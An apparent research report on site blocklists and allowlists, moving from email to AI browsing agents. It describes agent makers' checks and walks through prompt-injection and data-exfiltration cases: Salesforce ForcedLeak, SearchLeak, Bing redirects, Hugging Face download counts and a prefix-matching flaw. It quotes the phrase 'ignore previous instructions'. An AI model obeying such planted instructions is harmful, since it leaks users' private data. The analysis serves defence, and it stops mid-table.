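An operator can start by checking who sent the evidence. For email, that means ignoring a domain named in a message unless cryptographic signatures or the domain's published list of servers confirm it. This check takes few resources and would stop the forged listings by the three operators, but it doesn't help when the victim's own server sent the message. In cases like Tor's, a service could ignore traffic until the other side has completed a two-way connection, which is hard to do from a forged address. However, the service would then miss many real scans.

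Requiring independent corroboration means waiting for evidence from several sources before listing anyone. Li and colleagues recommend combining several traps and examining samples of the mail itself. But corroboration can delay listing. Moore and Clayton compared PhishTank with a company whose staff judged sites themselves. Both received reports at about the same time, but PhishTank confirmed the average ordinary phishing site 16 hours after the company did. In the earlier cost model, a delay that long keeps source rotation profitable. Corroboration also misses attacks on a single target.

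An operator can weigh evidence by the reporter's history. PhishTank's data supports this, since voters there rejected 44% of reports from people who had submitted only one, but 1.2% of reports from the most active submitters. But this would discount good evidence from newcomers and give attackers a reason to bribe or hack the few trusted reporters. The operator can also demand more evidence against a server with a clean ten-year record. This would protect Gmail's servers, but also a phisher who has broken into an old and respected website.

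Short first listings limit the damage from any one piece of false evidence. If the first listing lasted one day instead of seven, a victim would lose a seventh as much time. But as calculated earlier, persistent abusers would spend much more time off the list if the operator were slow to relist them. Short listings also don't stop an attacker who keeps producing false evidence.

Human review is most useful for large targets, where a mistake affects millions of people. An employee would have recognized eBay's address at once. But SpamCop and Mailspike had already cited the cost of staff as an obstacle, and reviewing only large targets leaves out small parties such as Immich. Operators can also exempt well-known servers in advance, though only four of the 29 operators in the HADES study published such a list, and none of the five most widely used did.

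Some operators show a listed party the message that caused the listing, which helps an innocent owner find the fault or contest the evidence. Li and colleagues advise against this because the message can reveal where the traps are. Withholding it makes the list harder to poison, but it also makes it harder for innocent owners to appeal.

### A list fed by agents' reports

Developers could pool reports from AI agents as email operators pool reports of spam. Whenever an agent detected an injected instruction, it would report the page, and other agents would avoid the site. The email cases suggest, but do not show, that such a list would be easy to poison.

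Suppose someone plants an instruction in a comment on a competitor's shop page. Agents that visit the page detect and report it. If the blocklist's operator lists the whole host, the shop loses every customer whose agent uses the list, although its owner wrote nothing hostile. Real attackers could cause the same listing unintentionally, since Khodayari and colleagues found that injected instructions already appear in comments and job postings.

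Several of the defences for email would not help here. Weighting reporters by their history would not discount these reports, because they are accurate and come from honest agents with good records. Requiring corroboration would also fail, because a hundred agents that read the same comment will make the same report. The error is treating an instruction found on a host as evidence against the host's owner.

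A blocklist would still need corroboration to handle ordinary mistakes. In *BrowseSafe++* (2026), a benchmark for detecting prompt injection, Claude Opus 5.5 had the lowest false-positive rate of the leading general models, but it still flagged 3.8–4.8% of harmless pages. Suppose the 3.8% rate held for ordinary browsing and one page in 10,000 contained an injection. In a million page visits, agents would meet 100 real injections and wrongly report about 38,000 harmless pages. Requiring two reports with independent errors would cut the false reports to about 1,400, and requiring three would cut them to about 54.

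Those errors are unlikely to be independent, because similar models tend to be confused by similar pages. Requiring agreement would also discard real detections. An agent may read a page as raw code, as simplified text or as an outline of its buttons and links. In the same benchmark, 18% of the attacks that the model GPT-OSS detected were visible to it in only one of these three forms. Two honest agents running the same model could therefore disagree about a page if they read it in different forms.

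Human review is harder than it was for PhishTank, where a voter could open the suspected site. *A Whole New World* (2025) describes websites that detect agents and send them a different page from the one people see. A reviewer who opens the address in a browser may find nothing wrong and dismiss a true report. Agents could attach a copy of the page they received, but an attacker could forge one, and a genuine copy might contain the user's private data.

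Poisoning can also make a malicious source look safe. One experiment in *AuthRank* (2025) used a language-model system that answers security questions from a collection of published articles. The experimenters added one fake blog post calling an attacker's domain harmless, and without a defence the system accepted the claim. Weighting sources by credibility corrected the answer. An operator who used a model to summarize public reports about a site would need similar weighting, but it could make the model overlook an accurate warning from an obscure blog.

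The most promising defence for agents is to list a single page instead of the whole host. The detector in *WebSentinel* (2026) picks out suspicious passages on a page and compares each with the rest of the content, so it can locate injected text as well as detect it. A report could then identify the comment, and the operator could list that page briefly and ask the site to delete the text. This requires more work per report, and an attacker can post on many pages. If the site repeatedly ignored such requests, the operator would have evidence about the owner's own conduct and a better reason to list the whole host.

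## 2025–2026: what deployed agents check before they open a page

Companies that make AI agents have built their own checks rather than wait for a shared list of this kind. Before an agent opens a page, its software may check the site's record, its category, its relevance to the user's task, or whether the page's exact address is already public. Each check misses different attacks and blocks different honest sites.

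### Lawrence's case against relying on site lists

In *AI Injection Attacks* (September 2025), Eric Lawrence considers whether SmartScreen, the service he works on, could protect agents as it protects people. He says it should and does keep agents away from known bad sites, but he calls this "wildly insufficient". The set of bad sites grows by the second, and he doubts the service would even recognise a site carrying out prompt injection.

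SmartScreen also cannot admit only trustworthy sites, because no list of them exists. Even a correct list would let in hostile text that strangers had posted on those sites.

Lawrence also considers limiting what the agent can do. A person could approve every step, or the agent could run on an isolated virtual machine with no access to the user's accounts. A hijacked agent could then do little damage, but it also couldn't book a restaurant, order flowers and email a reminder to the user's wife. Lawrence doubts that ordinary customers will choose the weaker product. He compares the agent makers to the nuclear powers of the late 1950s, each building more weapons because it feared the other already had.

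### Microsoft Edge: an allowlist for testers, then blocklists

Seven weeks later, Microsoft released a preview of an agent that uses an allowlist by default. In Actions in Edge, the company's assistant Copilot clicks and types in the user's browser. Microsoft's *Considerations for Safe Agentic Browsing* (2025) describes four controls on where it could go:

- **Balanced Mode**, the default, let the agent open sites on a list that Microsoft had curated. It needed the user's approval for any other site.
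- **Strict Mode** overrode the curated list, so the user had to approve every site.
- **SmartScreen** kept running while the agent browsed. A person can click through some browser warnings, but Edge prevented the agent from bypassing a SmartScreen block.
- **A global blocklist** covered sites that Microsoft considered unsafe for Copilot to read.

Microsoft said it could block a site through SmartScreen within minutes and update the global blocklist within hours. Both periods begin only after someone has identified the site as dangerous, so faster distribution doesn't help the earliest visitors. Those visitors accounted for most of the visits in Oest and colleagues' phishing study.

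Edge also used a second model to check whether the agent had drifted from its task. In Microsoft's example, the agent stops, reports that English Wikipedia might not be related to the current action, and asks whether to continue. Wikipedia would pass almost any reputation test, but it might still be irrelevant to a task such as booking a restaurant.

The feature is now called Browse with Copilot, and Microsoft is releasing it to Microsoft 365 Premium subscribers in the United States. Microsoft's current consumer help page describes blocklists for high-risk sites, such as adult content and gambling, and a setting for sites the user never wants Copilot to visit. Copilot may still ask for approval if a site seems unrelated to the task. The help page doesn't mention a curated default list. If Microsoft has dropped it, a site no longer needs approval just because it is unfamiliar. The commercial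 pressure Lawrence described could explain that change, but a list meant for a small group of testers may also have been too short for paying customers.

Businesses still get an allowlist. According to Microsoft's *Configure browsing with Copilot*, Copilot can browse only domains that the company's administrator has allowed, and the feature isn't available until the administrator adds some. The administrator can turn on a list, published by Microsoft, of sites commonly used at work and make exceptions with a blocklist. Employees can see in their settings which sites Copilot may use.

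An allowlist is easier to run for an office than for consumers. An employer can work out which sites the staff need and pay someone to handle requests for more. Users of a consumer agent may ask for any site, and nobody has the job of approving those missing from the list.

### Claude Code: two lists and a question to Anthropic

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, reads web pages through a tool called WebFetch. It uses a short allowlist to decide when it can skip asking the user, and a blocklist to decide what it must not fetch at all. The documentation that Anthropic published as of September 2026, together with its guide to permission rules, gives this procedure:

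1. Claude Code applies the user's own rules for the host, checking first for a rule that denies access, then for one that requires a question, then for one that allows access. A rule for `example.com` doesn't cover `api.example.com`, which needs a separate entry or a wildcard.
2. If no rule applies, Claude Code checks a built-in set of documentation sites that Anthropic has approved in advance. In the modes that normally ask the user, it fetches from these sites without asking.
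3. For any other host in those modes, the user can approve one fetch, approve the domain for future work on the same project, or refuse.
4. Whatever the user's rules allow, Claude Code asks Anthropic whether the host is on its blocklist before fetching the page.
5. If the page redirects to a different host, the tool stops and reports the new address. Claude has to make a second request to go there.
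6. A separate, smaller model usually reads the page and answers Claude's question about it, so Claude doesn't see the full text.

Step 3 now happens less often. Anthropic states in its latest documentation that terminal and VS Code sessions start in "auto mode" by default. In this mode, a classifier reviews fetches in place of the user and can block them, but the user is still asked if one of their own rules requires it.

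Earlier versions of the approved-site check in step 2 matched host names incorrectly and approved an entire host where anyone can publish. Anthropic has since fixed these flaws, according to two public vulnerability records, NIST's *CVE-2026-24052 Detail* and INCIBE's *CVE-2026-54316* (2026).

According to Anthropic's *Data usage*, the blocklist query in step 4 sends the host name, but not the full address or the page's contents, and Claude Code caches the result for five minutes. Anthropic therefore learns more about which sites its users' agents try to open than Google would from the partial hashes that Safe Browsing sends. The check runs even when a customer uses Claude through another company's cloud service, unless the customer turns it off.

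When a query fails, Safe Browsing falls back on stored lists. But if a company's firewall blocks Anthropic's server, WebFetch can't fetch anything until an administrator unblocks the server or disables the check. Refusing to fetch is safer against an attacker who can interrupt the query, but it makes every user of the check depend on one server.

These rules cover only WebFetch. Anthropic warns that if the user has also let Claude run shell commands, Claude can download a page from any address with a command such as `curl`. A company that wants a firm limit has to restrict those commands' network connections too.

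Anthropic calls its list a "safety blocklist" but doesn't explain in that documentation what gets a site onto it. Shilkov (2025), in *Inside Claude Code's Web Tools*, examined the program's behaviour from outside and sent a query about his own blog. The reply gave the domain and a single yes-or-no value, which was yes. Shilkov guessed that the list covered obviously malicious domains, and perhaps sites that refuse crawlers or pose copyright problems, but he called the exact rules "opaque". If his guess is right, a "no" could mean that a site is dangerous or merely that its owner doesn't want automated visitors. MAPS listings were similarly ambiguous.

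### Claude's browser extension: blocking by category

Claude in Chrome, Anthropic's browser extension, works in the user's browser, often with accounts the user is already signed in to. Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely* gives the current rules. Claude can't open adult sites or known sites for pirated content, and it asks permission before opening financial sites. Business administrators can add an allowlist or a blocklist. Organizations that handle health data under the American privacy law HIPAA start with the extension off. If they turn it on, it can't open any site until an owner allows specific sites or changes this default.

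The browser built into Anthropic's desktop app uses the same safeguards. Claude also asks before acting on a site for the first time, according to Anthropic's *Use the built-in browser in Claude Cowork*.

The two blocked categories have little to do with prompt injection, since a page with a pirated film can be free of hostile text. Someone can also post a hostile comment on a respected newspaper's site. Financial sites are sensitive because a hijacked agent could do more damage there. Anthropic leaves much of the judgement about reputation to users. It advises them to start with sites they trust and to avoid unfamiliar sites and sites with content from unknown people.

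The extension relies more on inspecting content and actions. One classifier scans incoming text for injected instructions, and another checks each action before Claude takes it. Anthropic reports that with Claude Opus 4.8, attacks succeeded less than 0.08% of the time in internal tests that combined techniques known to work. That figure covers all the safeguards together, so it doesn't measure what the site blocks contribute.

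### Google Chrome: relevance in place of reputation

Google's agent in Chrome mainly checks whether a site is relevant to the user's request. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes the design in terms of "origins". An origin is a combination of protocol, host name and port number, and roughly corresponds to one website. Chrome already keeps origins apart so that one website can't read another's data. An agent weakens that separation because it can read a message on one site and type its contents into another.

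Suppose the user asks the agent to find a recipe and put the ingredients in a shopping basket. The full design works as follows:

1. The planning model, which reads web pages and is therefore open to manipulation, proposes a recipe site.
2. A separate gating function decides whether that origin is relevant to the request. It never sees the content of web pages, so hostile text can't reach it directly.
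3. If the planning model wrote the address itself, a fixed rule requires the address to be a known public one.
4. If the site is on a list of sensitive sites, such as those for banking or medical records, the user has to confirm the visit.
5. Chrome lets the agent read the recipe site, but not necessarily click or type there. The shop goes into a second set of origins, where the agent can do both.
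6. While the agent works, Safe Browsing looks for ordinary scams and another classifier looks for injected instructions. If a page contains a frame from an unrelated origin, such as an advertisement, Chrome doesn't pass that frame to the model.

At launch, Google used a simpler version with one set of origins for both reading and acting. Google Cloud has since described the same layered approach for the agent that Chrome now calls auto browse.

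A relevance test is more likely than an allowlist based on track record to admit an unknown shop, because a shop can be relevant on its first day. The test also blocks some hostile text on reputable pages, since many advertisements load from another origin. But a hostile product review usually loads from the shop's own origin, so it passes with the rest of the page. An attacker can also pass the test by building a relevant site, such as a recipe site.

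### ChatGPT: has anyone seen this exact address?

In January 2026, OpenAI gave two reasons why a list of trusted sites wasn't enough. The first was the redirect problem described earlier. The second was that people also visit many less popular sites, so a strict list would produce frequent false alarms and teach users to click through them.

Redirects to other hosts are a problem for poorly built checks more than for lists in general. Claude Code, for example, treats a redirect to another host as a new request and checks the new host. A more serious problem is that a list covering most of what people want to read has to include sites that nobody has examined closely.

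OpenAI therefore stopped judging the site and checked instead whether the exact address was already public. The check has four steps:

1. A crawler explores the public web, as a search engine's does, and records the addresses it finds. It has no access to users' conversations, accounts or personal data.
2. When an agent is about to load an address automatically, OpenAI's software looks for that exact address in the crawler's record.
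3. If the address is there, the agent loads the page or image.
4. If it isn't, the software either tells the agent to try a different website or warns the user. The warning explains that the link isn't verified and may share information from the conversation.

The crawler is unlikely to have recorded a URL that an attacker designed to carry private data, whichever domain it is on. The table compares the result with that of ordinary site lists.

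| Address | Blocklist of sites | Allowlist of well-known sites | Exact-address check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known public page with hostile instructions, on an obscure site with no record | Opens | Refuses | Opens |
| Address on a well-known site with the user's email address added | Opens | Opens | Refuses or warns |
| Honest shop's page, published this morning | Opens | Refuses | Refuses or warns until the crawler finds it |

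OpenAI aims to guarantee only that an agent won't quietly leak a user's data through the URL it requests. It doesn't promise that the page is accurate or that the site won't try to deceive the user. The check approves a hostile page as readily as an honest one if both are public, as the first row of the table shows.

Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, by a security researcher who reported the problem to OpenAI in 2023, notes that small leaks remain possible even under the narrower guarantee, as OpenAI acknowledges in its technical paper. He also warns that the check protects only the products whose developers use it, and recalls that the first version, introduced in December 2023, was missing from OpenAI's Mac and iPhone apps. OpenAI did not make clear how that version decided that an address was safe, so outsiders had to work out the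 rules by experiment. He still considers the new design a significant improvement.

The exact-address check also raises false alarms, because the crawler may never have seen the address of a page published this morning, an unlisted document or a search result for unusual terms. According to Embrace The Red, ChatGPT appears to accept an address the user types into the conversation, which removes many unnecessary warnings. That exception doesn't help an agent that finds a new page by itself.

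Anthropic's developer tool for fetching pages uses a related rule. Claude can fetch only addresses that have already appeared in the conversation, so it can't invent one to send data out. Willison (2025), in *Claude API*, welcomed that restriction but pointed out that many applications paste untrusted text into what the software treats as the user's message, so an address planted there counts as one the user supplied. OpenAI's rule avoids this problem because its record comes from outside the conversation. In Claude's consumer chat, the tool accepts exact addresses from the user or from search results. Willison (2026), in *How I tricked Claude into leaking your deepest, darkest secrets*, reports that a researcher later found a loophole.

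In June 2026, OpenAI began offering a stricter setting, Lockdown Mode, to personal and small-business accounts. It limits the outbound requests that could carry data to an attacker. OpenAI warns that hostile text in a cached page or an uploaded file can still distort the answer (quoted by Willison, 2026, in *OpenAI Help*).

### When an agent skips a site

Visitors to Immich's sites could see the mistaken warning and tell the developers about it. If 10,000 people see such a warning and one in a thousand writes to the owner, the owner gets ten messages. The owner may get none from 10,000 agents that skip the site and find what they need elsewhere.

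OpenAI's instruction to try a different website can lead an agent to leave out a site without the user noticing. In Chrome, when the model that reviews the agent's plans rejects a step, the planning model uses its feedback to make a new plan. Parker writes that control can return to the user after repeated failures, so a single rejected site need not interrupt the task. If the excluded shop had the lowest price, a user looking for that price gets a wrong answer and has no reason to suspect it.

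Some designs leave more evidence. Edge asks the user about a site that seems unrelated to the task, and Chrome keeps a log of the agent's steps. Anthropic tells Claude Code users what to do when Claude reports that it couldn't fetch a page, but a user who sees that message may blame the site for a refusal that came from Anthropic's list. Logs help only people who read them, and most people delegate a task so they don't have to follow each step.

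The site's owner has even less information. Claude Code checks the host before it fetches anything, so a blocked site receives no page request to record. Requests that go through carry a label beginning with "Claude-User", which lets an owner count successful visits. A low count could mean that Anthropic has blocked the site or that few users asked about it.

Public complaints about these checks are scarce and are a poor measure of how often the checks are wrong. In one, *Please add WebFetchSafe tool*, a user of the coding tool Cursor asked for a safer way to fetch pages. The user's company restricts its cloud agents to an allowlist of sites to keep out hostile text. Employees often ask an agent to make an app work like one described in an article, and the agent can't open the article because its site isn't on the list. The user noticed the problem because someone had supplied the link, but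 site owners would have no similar clue if an agent skipped their site during a general search.

### Published rules and appeals

Lewis and Sergeant's standard calls for published criteria and a route to removal. By that standard, agent makers explain their general methods fairly well but offer little to the owner of a blocked site.

| Check | What the maker discloses | Way for a site owner to object |
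|---|---|---|
| Edge, consumer version | Examples of blocked categories | None given |
| Edge, business version | The optional list of work sites | Ask the customer's administrator |
| Claude Code | That Anthropic keeps a blocklist of hosts | None given |
| Claude in Chrome | Blocked categories | None given for wrongly blocked sites |
| Chrome's relevance test | The general method | None given |
| ChatGPT's exact-address check | The rule and its purpose | None given |

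These entries cover the agent's own checks. Where Chrome also relies on Safe Browsing, the owner of a listed site can ask Google for a review through Search Console, as Immich did. The owner first has to learn that the site is listed, which is easier when the same list also triggers warnings for human visitors.

For Claude in Chrome, Anthropic invites reports only of sites that are missing from a blocked category they belong in. These reports can help fill gaps in the list, but they don't identify sites that were blocked by mistake. A second address for reporting those sites would be easy to set up, though someone would still have to read the requests, including those from attackers.

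An appeals process suits some of these checks better than others. Anthropic could correct a wrong entry on its host blocklist once, for everyone. OpenAI could add a missing public page to its index, though the crawler may do so anyway. But when Chrome classifies a shop as irrelevant to one person's request, there is no lasting entry to remove, and the next request may produce a different result. Only the user could correct that mistake in time, and only if the agent names the sites it skipped and explains why.

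## 2025–2026: attacks on agents through trusted sites

An attacker whose own site is not on an agent's allowlist can try to use a site that is. The agent must first read hostile text, for example in a comment or an email, which can then direct it to an address that the software opens without asking. PromptArmor, a security company, warns in *What domains should I add to my allowlist?* (2026) that an agent following an attacker's instructions will still trust every listed domain.

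Researchers documented several such flaws in 2025 and 2026. Each list contained names that looked reasonable, but private data could still reach a stranger.

### A comparison that checked only the beginning

Claude Code fetches pages from approved documentation sites without asking the user. Before version 1.0.111, it recognized those sites by checking whether a domain name started with an approved one. NIST gives the example `modelcontextprotocol.io.example.com`, which starts with an approved name but belongs to the owner of `example.com`, because the owner of a domain can put any words in front of it.

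An attacker could therefore have registered a domain, put an approved name at the front, and received requests that Claude Code sent without the user's approval. Those requests could have carried private data. GitHub rated the flaw's severity 7.1 out of 10. NIST's record, published on 3 February 2026 after Anthropic had patched the flaw, contains no report of an actual attack.

The general fix is to compare the whole host name. If a rule also covers subdomains, the software should compare from the right and include the dot before the domain, because otherwise `notexample.com` would pass as `example.com`. Developers can test for this error with a few misleading names, since the result depends only on spelling. Comparing the whole name also rejects the Cyrillic look-alikes described earlier, although they may still fool a person whom the software then asks for approval.

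### An approved site where anyone can publish

Claude Code also approved `huggingface.co` in advance, and it compared that name correctly. Anyone can publish AI models and data on Hugging Face. According to MITRE's *Claude Code* (2026), an entry in the public catalogue of software flaws, the approval covered the bare host name, so Claude Code could fetch any file on the site without asking, including files in an attacker's repositories. The user's restrictions on the agent's tools did not apply to these requests.

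Putting a secret in a Hugging Face URL would achieve little, because an attacker can't normally read the site's server logs. But Hugging Face counts requests for certain files as downloads. An attacker could have used hostile text to tell Claude which of the attacker's files to request, so that changes in the download counts encoded a password or part of a document. Anyone monitoring the connection would have seen only requests to an approved site.

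The flaw affected every version from 0.2.54 until Anthropic fixed it in 2.1.163. MITRE's entry rates its severity as medium, 6 out of 10, partly because an attacker first had to get hostile text into the session. The US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded no exploitation.

Many other commonly approved hosts have the same weakness. PromptArmor's examples include GitHub and the npm registry of software packages, where a hijacked agent could publish a user's data. `docs.google.com` hosts Google Forms as well as documents, and an ordinary page request can submit an answer to an attacker's form. Wildcards are even riskier. An administrator who wants an agent to reach one storage folder on Amazon's cloud may approve `*.amazonaws.com`, which also approves every other Amazon customer's folders.

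A host can cause this problem even through a part of its site where strangers can't publish. Web pages can give the browser a content security policy, a list of the hosts from which it may load scripts, images and other material. Willison (2026) describes an attack on ChatGPT's website, whose policy allowed scripts from a few domains, including YouTube. An outsider could make one YouTube service return code they had supplied, and the browser ran it because it came from YouTube. An attacker could use this to build a ChatGPT share link that stole private data from any signed-in user who opened it. OpenAI closed the hole and paid a $5,000 reward.

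### A trusted link that leads somewhere else

ChatGPT checks most links and images before displaying them. Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT url_safe Mechanism Bypass* (2025), a security company's advisory, reports that this check always passed addresses on `bing.com`. Bing's search results use tracking links that start at `bing.com` and forward the visitor to the listed site, which Tenable called an "open redirect as a service". Every site that Bing had indexed could therefore also be reached through a `bing.com` address.

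An attacker can't add a secret to one of these tracking links because the links can't be altered. However, ChatGPT could be told to choose among several fixed links, and each choice would reveal something about the secret to the owner of the linked sites. Tenable's *HackedGPT* showed that hostile text in a blog comment could make ChatGPT leak a user's private information this way. Hugging Face's download counts could leak data on the same principle.

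The repair was slow. Tenable reported the problem on 10 December 2024, and OpenAI acknowledged the report the same day. Tenable was still asking for updates on 4 March 2025, and its advisory listed the problem as unresolved. Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT Prompt Injection via ?q= Parameter in Web Interface*, about a flaw it reported that April, records that OpenAI had improved the link check. Embrace The Red dates a stronger version to around August 2025 and credits it with stopping several earlier attacks. But in November, Tenable wrote only that OpenAI had fixed "some" of its seven findings.

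OpenAI now checks a link's exact address instead of relying on its domain's reputation. But a Bing tracking link is a fixed address, so it could pass this check if OpenAI's crawler had recorded it.

Microsoft has fixed a related flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot Enterprise Search, which the security company Varonis named SearchLeak. The Next Web reports that one click on a genuine `microsoft.com` link could have exposed a user's emails, calendar entries and indexed files. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, says the attack combined three weaknesses. The third was that Copilot's content security policy allowed images from Bing, whose image search would fetch an outside address on request.

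With an ordinary redirect, the user's software makes the second request and can check the new address. In SearchLeak, Bing's server made the second request, so the user's browser could check only Bing's address.

### A trusted name with a new owner

Salesforce's Agentforce runs agents that work with companies' customer records. In September 2025 the security company Noma published an attack on it called ForcedLeak. The Hacker News (2025) and Hackread's *ForcedLeak Flaw in Salesforce Agentforce AI Agent Exposed CRM Data* describe how it worked:

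1. A stranger filled in a company's public contact form and included hostile instructions. Salesforce stored the form as a sales lead.
2. When Agentforce later processed the lead, the agent treated those instructions as part of its task.
3. The agent collected customer data and put it in the address of an image.
4. Salesforce's content security policy still trusted the image's domain, `my-salesforce-cms.com`, although the registration had expired. Anyone could buy the domain for $5.

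In Noma's test, the data reached the researchers' server. The data at risk included customers' contact details, sales plans and internal messages. An attacker could have paid $5 for a domain name that Salesforce had already approved, without building up a reputation or breaking into anyone's server.

ThaiCERT's *ForcedLeak Vulnerability in Salesforce Agentforce Risks CRM Data Exposure via Prompt Injection* dates Noma's report to 28 July and Salesforce's main fix to 8 September. Salesforce regained control of the expired domain and stopped its agents from sending output to addresses not on a trusted list. It fixed an out-of-date allowlist with a stricter one, which will protect customers only if someone notices when its entries expire.

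Search results can give expired domains a similar advantage. *Web Hole attack targets AI agents via abandoned sites* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that the security company AIR ran about 2,000 queries an agent might make and examined roughly 6,500 sites. Thirty-six of the sites still appeared in the results even though nobody owned their domains anymore. They included `pyquestions.com` and `thestackoverflow.com`, which appeared in results for programming questions.

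That is about one site in 180. If the rate held elsewhere, an allowlist of 1,000 sites compiled from search results would include five or six domain names that anyone could buy. Carefully chosen lists should include fewer, but some agents in effect use search results as an allowlist. Claude's consumer chat, for example, accepts any address that its search tool returns.

AIR reported no actual attacks through the 36 domains. Antipov (2026) points out in *Домен умер, но поисковик о нём помнит* ("The domain died, but the search engine remembers it") that the researchers described a possible route for attacks. The researchers did find other sites that addressed agents directly, and a GitHub repository with malicious commands in its introductory file.

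### The trust that expired domains keep

Criminals were exploiting old domain names long before agents existed. In *Domain-Z* (2016), Lever, Walls and colleagues named the problem residual trust, because a domain's past reputation passes to its next owner. They compared six years of expired domains with public blocklists and found 27,758 that were listed only after they had expired and changed hands, almost 8.7% of all domains listed in that period. They counted 784 such cases from 2009 to 2012 and more than 9,000 in 2014 alone.

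One of their examples involves a list that closely resembles an agent's allowlist. Many Debian Linux users had added `debian-multimedia.org` to the list of sites from which their computers fetched software. The site's owner moved to a new name and let the old one expire, and a stranger registered it. The stranger could then offer software updates to every computer that still had the old entry. Debian's maintainers had to ask users to remove the entry by hand.

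A listed domain may expire without causing any visible fault. Infoblox, a company that runs domain lookups for businesses, describes a domain that a marketing service had used to deliver material to major media sites. The domain expired and returned nothing for years, apparently without anyone noticing. In February 2026 an attacker registered it and began sending those sites' visitors to malware.

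Buyers registered about 65,000 previously used domains a day in the first half of 2026, according to Infoblox. Such domains make up nearly a fifth of new registrations under general endings such as `.com`. Most are not attacks. Some buyers are investors, and some are security researchers who want to keep a domain from attackers. Muzammil, Ansari and colleagues (2026), in *Echoes of the Past*, found 1.5 million re-registered domains over 32 days in 2025. Infoblox's customers looked up 66,000 of them, and the researchers classified over 9,000 of those as malicious. Gambling sites were the largest malicious group, so the total is a poor guide to how many could be used against agents.

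### What each remedy leaves open

The table shows whether each remedy would stop the four kinds of attack.

| Remedy | Look-alike name | Strangers' content on an approved host | Redirect | New owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compare whole host names | Yes | No | No | No |
| Approve paths as well as hosts | No | Partly | Partly | No |
| Check again after each redirect | No | No | Partly | No |
| Expire entries when the owner changes | No | No | No | Partly |
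| Keep separate lists for reading and sending | No | Partly | Partly | No |

#### Paths as well as hosts

With a path rule, a developer could approve the repositories of named publishers on Hugging Face and have the agent ask about the rest. It would also have helped with Bing, because a developer could approve its search pages but not the paths that redirect visitors to other sites.

The software has to compare paths as carefully as host names. If it accepts every path that begins with `/acme`, it will also accept `/acme-files`, which may belong to someone else. Claude Code's `startsWith` check had the same flaw with host names. The rule should therefore end at a slash.

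A path rule can't separate an article from the comments below it, because both have the same address. It also doesn't help after a site changes owners, since the new owner controls every path. Using path rules means maintaining more entries, too.

#### Checking again after a redirect

Claude Code already treats a redirect to another host as a new request. ChatGPT's developers faced a harder case, because a user's browser automatically loads the images in an answer and follows redirects. To check the destination first, they would have to send the request from their own server, read where the link redirects, and stop before following it.

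Even this would have missed SearchLeak, because Bing fetched the outside address itself and sent no redirect back. The only safe options with such a service are to leave it off the list or to approve only the paths that don't fetch content for other people.

#### Expiring entries when the owner changes

The simplest check is whether each domain on the list still has an owner. It would have caught the expired Salesforce domain before anyone bought it, and all 36 of AIR's. In the typical timetable Lever and colleagues describe for generic top-level domains, the registrar deletes an expired domain, usually within 45 days. The old owner then has 30 days to recover it, and five days later anyone can register it. The domain is typically unreachable for those 35 days, so a weekly check would run about five times in that period. Infoblox warns that some country-code domains have a shorter recovery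 period or none.

If the list's operator misses that window, the domain's creation date may still reveal the change. Muzammil and colleagues treat a domain as re-registered when its current creation date is later than one in an older record. An operator could store the date with each entry and suspend the entry if the date changes. *What Gets Measured Gets Managed* (2025) proposes a related policy for websites that load external scripts. The policy blocks any domain registered after a chosen date, and an administrator could adapt it to target domains that had expired and been re-registered.

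Creation dates don't reveal every change of owner. Many country registries don't publish them, and a domain that changes hands before deletion usually keeps its original date. An attacker who buys a respected site from its owner therefore looks like the old owner. Registration records seldom help, because most now hide the owner's name for privacy. Lever and colleagues' algorithm, Alembic, looks for signs of a new owner in historical DNS data, but it can only flag likely changes for someone to investigate.

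A site's content can also become hostile without a change of owner. AIR describes an attacker who builds a useful site, waits until it ranks well and then changes the pages. Akamai warns about abandoned subdomains that still point to a rented server the company has given up. If an attacker takes over the server's address, the subdomain leads to the attacker's server, even though the company still owns the main domain.

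A stronger defence is to require proof of identity that doesn't transfer with the domain name. *Zombies in Alternate Realities* (2026) examined systems that keep using domain names after their registration lapses. Some attacks were impossible where the linked resource required a separate cryptographic key, because the name's new owner didn't have it. Debian offered its users this kind of protection for software updates, but many could ignore the warnings or had never installed the key. Ordinary websites don't sign their pages with a lasting key, so an agent can't make a similar check on most of the web.

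#### Separate lists for reading and sending

An agent that books a restaurant may need to read dozens of sites but send the user's name and telephone number to only one. A developer could therefore keep a long list of sites the agent may read and a much shorter list of sites it may send data to. The shorter list is easier to check for expired domain names and unwanted features. Salesforce's repair likewise limits where agents can send their output.

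An agent that can fetch live pages can leak data even if it is forbidden to submit forms, because the request for a page can itself carry data out. Having the agent read copies that a crawler made earlier is a more reliable safeguard, because the site then receives no request. But stored copies may be out of date, and they won't include pages behind a login.

If an agent must read live pages, its developer can restrict which addresses it chooses. Embrace The Red suggests storing each page for a few minutes, or refusing to open the same address twice in a session. Either would make it harder to spell out a secret through repeated requests, although a few characters could still leak.

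Claude's consumer chat already had a rule of this kind, but Willison reports that the researcher Ayush Paul got around it in 2026. Paul found that Claude would also follow links on a page it had fetched, and extracted a user's name, home city and employer by getting Claude to choose among such links. According to Willison, Anthropic closed the gap by stopping the tool from opening links it finds in fetched pages. The change also prevents Claude from following a legitimate link in an article, unless the user supplies the address or a search returns it.

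## 2025–2026: where injected instructions sit on the web and what a site list would catch

Researchers found the flaws in Claude Code, ChatGPT and Agentforce by attacking the products. Those tests don't show how often an agent encounters hostile text in ordinary use, or whether a site list could block that text without blocking much else. The most detailed evidence comes from Khodayari and colleagues' count of injected instructions on the public web, published in April 2026.

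### Counting injections in 1.2 billion addresses

They used Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and processed about half of the October 2025 edition. That came to 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts. The count took four steps:

1. They compiled 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection, such as "ignore previous instructions", from earlier research and reported attacks, and added variants by swapping words.
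2. They searched every page for these phrases. They also searched its HTTP headers, the technical lines that a server sends ahead of a page and that browsers don't display. This produced 27,860 matches.
3. They accepted every match in a header as genuine, because such a phrase has no ordinary use there.
4. They grouped the other matches and reviewed them, largely by hand, to discard tutorials, code samples and articles about prompt injection.

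The researchers discarded 57% of the phrase matches, which left 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages of 285 hosts. A filter that relied on the phrases alone would have been wrong about most of its matches.

trackr.live's *Half the Validated Prompt Injections Rode in HTTP Headers* (2026) objects to the third step, because about half of the injections that the researchers accepted were in headers and none of those went through the review. The rule seems reasonable, but it makes the header count less certain than the rest.

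Khodayari and colleagues also worked out who had written each injection:

| Author | Injections | Pages | Hosts | Affected pages per host |
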